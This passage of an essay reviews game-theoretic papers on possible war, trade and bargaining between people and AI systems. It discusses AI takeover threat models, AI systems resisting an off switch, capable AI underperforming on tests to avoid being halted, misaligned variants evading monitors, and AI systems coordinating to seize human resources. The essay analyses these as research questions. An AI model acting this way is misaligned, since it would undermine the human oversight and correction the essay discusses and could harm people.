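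The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker might trade for years, keep the proceeds and then attack. Such an attacker would hold back only if it expected future trade to be worth more than what it could seize.

### Why a costly war might still happen

War would destroy resources even if the two sides did not trade. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war between people and AI systems destroys 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect an average of 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that, as in Fearon's model of war between states.

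Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, starts from the same calculation but reaches a gloomier conclusion. He argues that three obstacles to a peaceful bargain are especially likely between people and AI systems: information failures, shifts in power and missing focal points.

An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about who would win a war. If people and AI systems each believed they had a 70 per cent chance, each would expect 56 per cent of all resources from war. Those shares add up to 112 per cent, so no division could satisfy both. Disagreement is likely because nobody has fought such a war before, and nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in new conditions, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone does not cause disagreement, since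 both sides might be equally unsure. But they may analyse evidence differently, both have reasons to bluff, and many people may assume that AI systems will always be docile.

Trade could make up for a modest disagreement. In this example, peace would again be better for both if trade were worth more than an extra 6 per cent to each side.

Shifts in power would be harder for trade to offset. Suppose the AI systems' chance of winning a war will soon rise from 50 to 90 per cent. People can expect 40 per cent of resources if they fight now but only 8 per cent if they fight later, so the AI systems could later keep the peace by offering them little more than 8 per cent. For people to be better off waiting, trade would have to be worth another 32 per cent of resources to them. They would also have to trust the stronger AI systems not to take those gains as well.

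Goldstein expects large shifts in the balance of power because AI systems improve with more data and computation, sometimes suddenly, and may help improve their successors. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and agreeing to let AI systems improve themselves would weaken people in the same way.

Focal points are obvious limits that enemies can settle on without negotiating, such as a river or a ban on nuclear weapons. They usually work because each side can break the limit if the other does. But AI systems might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in exchange for having their own spared, and the AI systems' data centres may be inside human cities. This is mainly a reason why a war might escalate, not why one would begin. Goldstein suggests clearly distinguishing civilian from military AI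 systems, or even giving AI systems a territory, for example in Antarctica.

He also recommends better measurement of AI systems' abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and contract and property rights as a way to make peace more valuable. The two papers are therefore compatible, but the second shows how much peace depends on measures other than trade.

### Could rights make AI systems more dangerous?

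An AI system that could own property could use it to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could attach duties to the rights. It could require AI systems to disclose how they use computing power, and forbid them to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. Fines would deter them because they would have property to lose. Since a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalty should reflect how much the violation helped the system escape control.

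People could also invest in defences. Even an unreliable off switch would make an attack by AI systems risky for them. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm AI systems far more than people.

These replies are persuasive only while people remain fairly strong. A court can fine an AI system only if somebody can make it pay. The threat to chip production is also less convincing if hospitals and power grids need a steady supply of the same chips. And by Goldstein's reasoning, AI systems would resist even an imperfect off switch, because accepting it would weaken them.

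Salib and Goldstein add that, at worst, giving AI systems rights would delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once. They concede that the later conflict could be worse if the AI system had by then grown strong enough to need nothing from people. But their claim that rights would not make conflict more likely depends on the default game, in which war is practically certain without rights. If people could have kept control peacefully for decades, letting AI systems accumulate wealth might create a new danger.

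### Would AI systems keep buying human labour?

Trade can last only if people have something to sell. They could sell land or computers, but only once. After that, Salib and Goldstein say, the argument that trade keeps the peace depends on human labour. People may remain better than AI systems at some tasks for a long time, especially delicate physical work. The argument is harder to make if an AI system does every job better than any person.

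Such a system might still hire people for work in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less by doing it than the system would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing it herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower.

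A person has only so many hours in a day, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy. Which of these is scarce matters a great deal to people. Suppose a day's maintenance on some servers would take an AI system an hour of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of energy. A person doing the same job needs 20 kilowatt-hours to live that day, but no chip time. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI system should hire the person whenever an hour of chip time is worth more to it than 18 kilowatt-hours. If energy is scarce and chips are plentiful, hiring the person would use 20 kilowatt-hours to save 2. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI system short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the power supply and let people starve.

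They answer that a very capable AI system might end the energy shortage, perhaps by helping to build fusion reactors. Chips would then be the scarce resource, and the more an AI system could do with each chip, the more it would gain by leaving other work to people. But it might instead learn to make chips cheaply, which would leave energy as the limit. This is plausible, because data centres and homes already compete for electricity in Ireland and West London.

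Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than not dealing with each other at all. It assumes that neither side can take the other's property. For trade to keep the peace, AI systems must gain more from hiring people than from taking what they own, after subtracting what the systems would lose in the fight. If robots make human workers slightly less useful each year, the total value of future trade may be too small to prevent a fight, even if each bargain still benefits both sides.

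People might respond by learning new skills. AI employers would have a reason to advertise the jobs they wanted done, and high wages would show which skills were valuable. But Salib and Goldstein worry that particular jobs could disappear within years, faster than people can retrain. They point out that outsourcing jobs from the United States to China in the early 2000s already left many people behind.

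### Can each side act as one player?

The games have two players, "people" and "AI systems". Salib and Goldstein defend this as a standard simplification, since models of war usually treat a whole country as one player. They add that it may be quite accurate for AI, because the first system of this kind might exist as millions of copies with the same goals and might discourage investment in rivals.

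The assumption that each side acts as a single party is less accurate for people. As Salib and Goldstein note, a developer that shuts down a system gets most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone. Peace could therefore be best for humanity even when an attack is best for one company. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that all would comply would be only 36 per cent.

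Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can make millions of people act consistently. Judges and police enforce the rules as written. Property law now puts them on the developer's side by default, and giving AI systems a right to make contracts would change that. This is a good answer within one country, but no court could make a rival government grant the same rights, and AI systems might not trust a promise that only some governments had made.

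AI systems could also be many separate actors rather than one. Goldstein describes how they might learn to act together, starting with strikes and moving on to shared funds, voting and a police force of their own. He points out that they could fight a guerrilla war without any government. To make this harder, he suggests building AI systems in many different ways and giving each a strong attachment to a particular country.

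The contract argument is stronger if AI systems are divided than if they are united. Courts can enforce contracts against a corporation because the state is much stronger than any single corporation. They could do the same with thousands of separate AI systems that had their own debts and customers. If the systems acted together and were roughly as powerful as humanity, nobody could reliably enforce a judgment against them, whether over a small contract or a contract not to attack.

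### Does the evidence from states carry over?

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on trade and peace among humans. Besides the studies of states, they cite work by Saumitra Jha, who found that Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they historically traded with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace.

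The studies of states mostly concern threats and limited force, whereas an attacker in Salib and Goldstein's game tries to remove its opponent permanently. A state can rarely do that to a trading partner, so its restraint is weak evidence that a player able to do it would also hold back.

Trade may also restrain states and communities for reasons that AI systems would not share. Exporters lobby their governments, and neighbours who do business get to know each other. The Israeli experiment changed how people voted, which shows that a financial stake can affect human attitudes. There is no evidence to show whether an AI system would respond to the same stake only as far as it served its goals, or more consistently than a person would.

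Unlike most trade, trade between people and AI systems also funds efforts to make each side unnecessary to the other. AI developers are trying to automate human work, and they replace old models with new ones. Both people and AI systems might therefore expect to lose the trade they depend on. In Copeland's theory, that expectation makes war more likely.

### How would shared infrastructure change the payoffs?

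In the default game, people and AI systems live side by side but do not need each other. If AI systems ran the power grid and people repaired it, either side that attacked the other would damage something it used itself. Both would also gain more from peace.

In the default game, a lone attacker gets 2,000 more than it would from peace. Shared infrastructure can make peace stable if, for each side, the extra benefit of peace and the damage an attacker would do to its own interests total more than 2,000. In the invented figures below, sharing the grid makes peace worth an extra 1,000 to each side. An attacker does 1,500 in damage to its own interests if it depends heavily on the grid and 500 if it does not.

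| Who depends heavily on the grid | People: lone attack or peace | AI systems: lone attack or peace | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared grid | 5,000 or 3,000 | 5,000 or 3,000 | War |
| Only people | 3,500 or 4,000 | 4,500 or 4,000 | War |
| Both | 3,500 or 4,000 | 3,500 or 4,000 | Peace or war |

When only people depend heavily on the grid, they would prefer peace, but the AI systems would still do better by attacking. People who foresee this will attack first. Connecting more infrastructure to AI therefore does not by itself make peace more likely. The AI systems must also need something they would lose in a war, such as human repair crews. If the AI systems learned to repair the grid themselves, the game would move from the last row back to the middle one.

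Even when both sides depend heavily on the grid, fear could start a war. If each side would still have 1,000 after both attacked, a side does better to attack once it thinks the chance of the other attacking is above one in three. People would have less reason to attack first if they could survive a surprise attack. If manual water pumps and stored food would leave them with 800 after such an attack instead of nothing, they would do better to wait unless the chance of an attack was above 71 per cent.

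The same preparations could worry the AI systems, because people who can manage without the grid can shut it down with less harm to themselves. If people's payoff from a lone attack rose from 3,500 to 3,800, they could safely wait only if the chance of an AI attack was no more than 50 per cent. That limit is still better than one in three, but the AI systems would have gained no protection and would face people with more reason to strike. People might reassure them by making a shutdown less final, for example by letting an independent body keep copies of their weights. An AI system that expected someone to restart it would risk less by waiting.

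## What happens to human leverage as AI systems need people less?

When people and AI systems share a power grid, human repair crews give the AI systems a reason to keep the peace, but only until machines can do the repairs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines what deal people could get as AI systems came to need them less. Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, rather than with war as Salib and Goldstein do, and finds that both sides can accept a peaceful deal that leaves people worse off than if AI had never existed.

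### Dividing the resources

In Mohseni's model, people and AI systems bargain over one unit of resources, which stands for everything both can use, such as land, energy and materials. If people get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. They must also receive some minimum share to keep human workers and institutions functioning, or the AI gets no useful help from them.

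Most of the model treats AI systems as a single party that uses its resources to pursue its own goal. Five quantities describe its position:

- Capability (κ) is how much the AI achieves per unit of resources when people cooperate.
- Independence (θ) is the fraction of that productivity the AI would keep without people. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it is self-sufficient.
- The AI's cost of conflict (γ) is the output it loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
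- Bargaining power (p) covers advantages such as patience and speed.
- Alignment (α) is the weight the AI gives to people's payoff relative to its own goal, from 0 to 1.

Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point), which for people may be much worse than life before AI. If a breakdown would leave people with half their old payoff of 0.63, they would do better to accept any deal worth more than 0.32. A breakdown could hurt people even without a war, because AI systems might outbid them for land and energy.

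### An AI that does not care about people

Suppose the AI gives people's payoff no weight, s is 5, and sustaining human work takes a tenth of the resources. If θ is 0.5, the AI could produce half of its potential output alone. It would produce more with people's help as long as it gave them less than half of the resources. People do better than before AI if they get more than a fifth of the resources, so any share between a fifth and a half benefits both sides.

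In general, the AI would give people at most 1 − θ in return for their help. People need 0.2 in this example, so exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.8. The AI's capability does not affect this limit. If the AI becomes ten times as capable, it produces ten times as much both with and without people, so the fraction it gains from their help stays the same.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI, because it would then concede up to 1 − θ + γ to avoid a breakdown.

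| Independence (θ) | AI's cost of conflict (γ) | Most the AI would concede | Could people get more than 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes, and both sides could gain |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes, but the AI would be better off without people |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes, but the AI would be better off without people |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |

At θ = 1, all of people's leverage comes from the harm they could do, and they need γ to be above 0.2. If the AI becomes ten times as capable while people can still destroy only the same amount of output, γ falls from 0.3 to 0.03. People could then keep their old standard of living only if maintaining it took less than 3 per cent of the resources, so s would have to be above 33 instead of 5.

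This decline depends on what people can destroy or withhold. If people held 30 per cent of the world's land and energy and a self-sufficient AI could not take it, the AI would lose 30 per cent of its potential output in a breakdown, however capable it became, and γ would stay at 0.3. Mohseni assumes that γ falls as capability grows, and sets it to zero in most of the results. This implies that AI systems could eventually seize or do without nearly everything people hold, which is a reasonable assumption for an AI far stronger than humanity but much less so for one that is only somewhat stronger.

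Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working or to stop them from walking away, whichever was more. In the example, the tenth of resources that sustains human work is worth 0.39 to people, less than the 0.63 they had before. Mohseni also considers a hypothetical path on which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On that path, people fall below their old standard of living when θ is about 0.34, although deals that would benefit both sides remain possible until θ reaches 0.67.

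Mohseni assumes that θ will rise with capability but does not try to show when. Cotra and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ by decades.

### How much would the AI have to care?

Once θ is 1 and people can do no damage, only the AI's concern for people can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni shows that α must be at least

κx / (κx + 0.63)

where x is now the share that restores people's old standard of living. With x at 0.2, the minimum is 0.24 when κ is 1, 0.76 when it is 10 and 0.97 when it is 100. The exact values depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so they cannot serve as targets for engineers. The upward trend holds in any fixed units, because a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with each unit of resources it leaves to people.

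The trend depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to people's. Mohseni tested thousands of combinations of parameter values by computer. When the AI's bargaining power, people's losses from a breakdown and θ were all high, the median α required was 0.98 if the AI's goals were insatiable, but only 0.51 if the value of its output did not grow with capability. The conclusion that alignment must be nearly perfect is therefore much less secure than the conclusion that exchange stops protecting people.

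An AI with modest goals might willingly feed and house everyone but still resist people's attempts to change those goals. The more reliably people could oversee the AI, the more it would have to care about them to accept their oversight.

### The transition

People might halt AI development before θ gets too high. This is the kind of commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. An AI could break any promise it makes now once it is stronger, so people will halt if they expect a worse deal later, even when continuing could benefit both sides.

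In a numerical example, Mohseni varies how independent the later AI is and how well it bargains. People halt wastefully in 65 per cent of these cases when the AI does not care about them. When α is 0.8, this rises to 86 per cent, because the AI's initial offer is so generous that people have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995. Binding the AI to later terms would solve the problem, but this has to be done while people can still halt, since anything they negotiate afterwards will reflect their weaker position.

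People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI would gain by doing badly on tests, whether or not it was aligned. Mohseni proves this for cases where hiding ability is easy and hard to detect, and highly capable systems are rare enough that people trust a low score. People would then learn little about capability from a poor result, and a system caught hiding its ability might still be aligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone.

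### Selection among AI variants

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the systems that people bargain with today may not be the ones they face later. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20 per cent of resources and misaligned variants keep everything. If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned variants will spread unless penalties take more than 20 per cent of their resources on average. Monitors who catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate half of the resources of those they catch impose an average loss of 25 per cent, which is enough to stop the spread. If the monitors catch only 30 per cent, the average loss falls to 15 per cent and the misaligned variants take over.

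Drawing monitors from the population of AI systems they watch adds a tipping point. In this example, misaligned variants die out if they start below 20 per cent of the population, but above that, too few honest monitors remain to stop them. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside that population.

This result describes a world in which AI systems control their own growth. At present, developers and customers decide which AI systems to run, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Dropping a misaligned system counts as a penalty in the model, but they can only do that if they recognise that it is misaligned.

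### Which people keep leverage?

This section has so far treated people as one party, but an AI may depend on some of them much more than others. If ten identical power companies could each supply a data centre, they would undercut one another until the winner got no more than it would have without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs electricity. To profit from the AI's need, a supplier must be hard to replace, or the suppliers must bargain together.

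In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 per cent of the population that controls an input the AI needs stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for them. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to do so when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains less well and would lose more in a breakdown. Both assumptions are plausible for people whom an AI could easily replace. Controlling chips or electricity may therefore preserve human leverage without helping most humans.

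### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system bargained against them or tried to seize power. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. This dependence on people protects them, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

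About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If companies replaced workers with AI, most people would have less to spend, and businesses would gain less by making what those people want. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If it automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry that officers and soldiers might refuse orders.

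Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than of how much they would lose. Norway remained a democracy after discovering oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are built first. But Norway still needed its people to staff its schools, army and oil rigs.

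People could also try to use one social system to correct another, for example by having the state redistribute AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence voters and laws.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food and energy. Both could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In Mohseni's terms, everyone else would then be bargaining with the owners, and α would measure how much the owners cared about them.

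### Could people prosper without leverage?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Smith (2024) argues that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid jobs even if AI did every job better. Human doctors might still see patients, for example, if the computing power that could replace them produced more value in engineering. Smith thinks more computing power would not end this advantage, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for that power.

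This argument, like Salib and Goldstein's version, works if chips are scarce but may fail if energy is scarce. When Smith republished the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed, and called for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that horses still work in entertainment, but far fewer horses have work than before the car.

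Mohseni replies that people must add more than the share of resources they need, not just something. If θ is 0.9, people add a tenth of the AI's output, which is too little if they need a fifth of the resources. But Smith expects AI to make society enormously rich. If s rose to 50, people would need only 2 per cent of the resources, and the limit on θ would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, or to nearly 0.98 if sustaining human work also became much cheaper. So Smith's optimism fits the model if the share of resources people need shrinks faster than the AI's need for people.

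In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree need not share the locals' values or have skills to sell them, as long as the locals respect property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they owned if robots used the same law with people as among themselves. But in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he warns that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

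A shared law would protect people best if AI systems could not rob them without endangering the systems' own property. But a law can protect its makers and exclude others, as when European settlers enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples. Mohseni agrees that a law would protect people if it still bound AI systems, but asks who would enforce it once people were weak. The enforcer would probably be another AI, whose alignment would then matter just as much.

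*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal rights for AI systems for reasons much like Salib and Goldstein's. In the discussion under it, Barnett argues that as people lose influence they become easier to harm, but AI systems also have less reason to harm them, just as few people today would gain anything by attacking hunter-gatherers. He doubts that even extortion by AI systems would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth, though he admits that he has not fully defended this.

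Mohseni accepts that people would keep their old standard of living if AI systems wanted nothing they had. The dispute is over whether AI systems would want people's land and energy. Hunter-gatherers have mostly kept their territory where farmers, ranchers and miners did not want it, which makes Barnett's analogy less comforting. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes adds that AI systems could agree among themselves to take everything people own, and that people would become less able to resist over time.

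Barnett also expects people to live off property instead of wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation could push wages below subsistence and still make most people vastly better off. Replying to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett compared people living off property to retirees with savings. Another commenter, Ian Turner, objected that AI systems would invest better than people and might end up owning everything.

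Both could be right for a long time. Suppose people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and people's wealth then grows by 5 per cent a year while that of AI systems grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, people would be about 11 times as rich, but their share of all wealth would have fallen from half to about 9 per cent. Whether they were better off would depend on the price of what they needed. If land, food and energy had become 20 times as expensive, many people could no longer afford them.

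Unequal partnerships in nature can also last a very long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy to most complex cells, have lived inside them for over a billion years. Mohseni answers that weak partners survive because the stronger one still needs them or controls their reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs. Farm animals show that a weaker species can become numerous under a stronger one's control, but few people would want to live that way.

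### Three ways to preserve leverage

Better outside options would protect people if cooperation failed. If they lost a tenth of their old payoff in a breakdown instead of half, their disagreement point would rise from 0.32 to 0.57. An AI that wanted their help would have to offer at least that much, and if it did not want their help, they could live on their reserves. This protection works whatever the AI's goals are, but in the model it cannot make people better off than they were before AI. If the outside options include farms and power stations that AI systems cannot seize, they also raise γ, and more capable AI does not erode that increase.

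Staying able to operate without AI means paying for equipment and workers that sit idle most of the time. A grid company that has three shifts a day and runs one shift a month without AI gives up the AI's help on only about 1 per cent of shifts, but it has to pay trained staff all year. Such preparations may also look like plans for an attack, since they would make it safer for people to shut AI systems down.

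Keeping AI dependent on inputs that people control, such as electricity, is the only one of the three that can keep θ low, so it offers the best chance of a relationship that benefits both sides when the AI does not care about people. But it can defeat its own purpose if it reduces s too much. Suppose a law requiring people to run all power stations kept θ at 0.7 when it would otherwise have reached 0.9. The AI would then concede up to 0.3 of the resources. If the law reduced s from 5 to 4, people would need a quarter of the resources, which a deal could still give them. If it reduced s to 3, they would need a third, which is more than the AI would concede.

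Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. A country that imposed one alone might also fall behind its rivals. Some existing policies reduce human leverage. Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage, which protects homes from shortages but also makes the data centres less dependent on the public grid. Cutting power to a data centre would also hurt any hospitals on the same line, so the threat is usable only if they have separate lines.

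Less concentrated supply helps people when they are buying AI services. Mohseni finds that competition among several independent AI systems to work with people can raise people's share to as much as 1 − θ. After the June 2026 withdrawal, many customers wanted a second supplier so they could keep working if the first one stopped. More suppliers also means duplicated development and more developers for regulators to watch, and a greater variety of AI systems gives misaligned ones more chances to spread unnoticed. Several vendors that build on the same model would add little protection.

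When people supply what AI systems need, spreading control more widely can destroy their leverage, because the AI systems can play one seller off against another. Power companies or governments could agree on common terms for supplying data centres to avoid undercutting each other. Such a cartel would make AI services more expensive, and any member could profit by offering better terms than the group had agreed. It would also have great power over everyone else who needed electricity, so its members would have to be accountable to the public as well as to each other.
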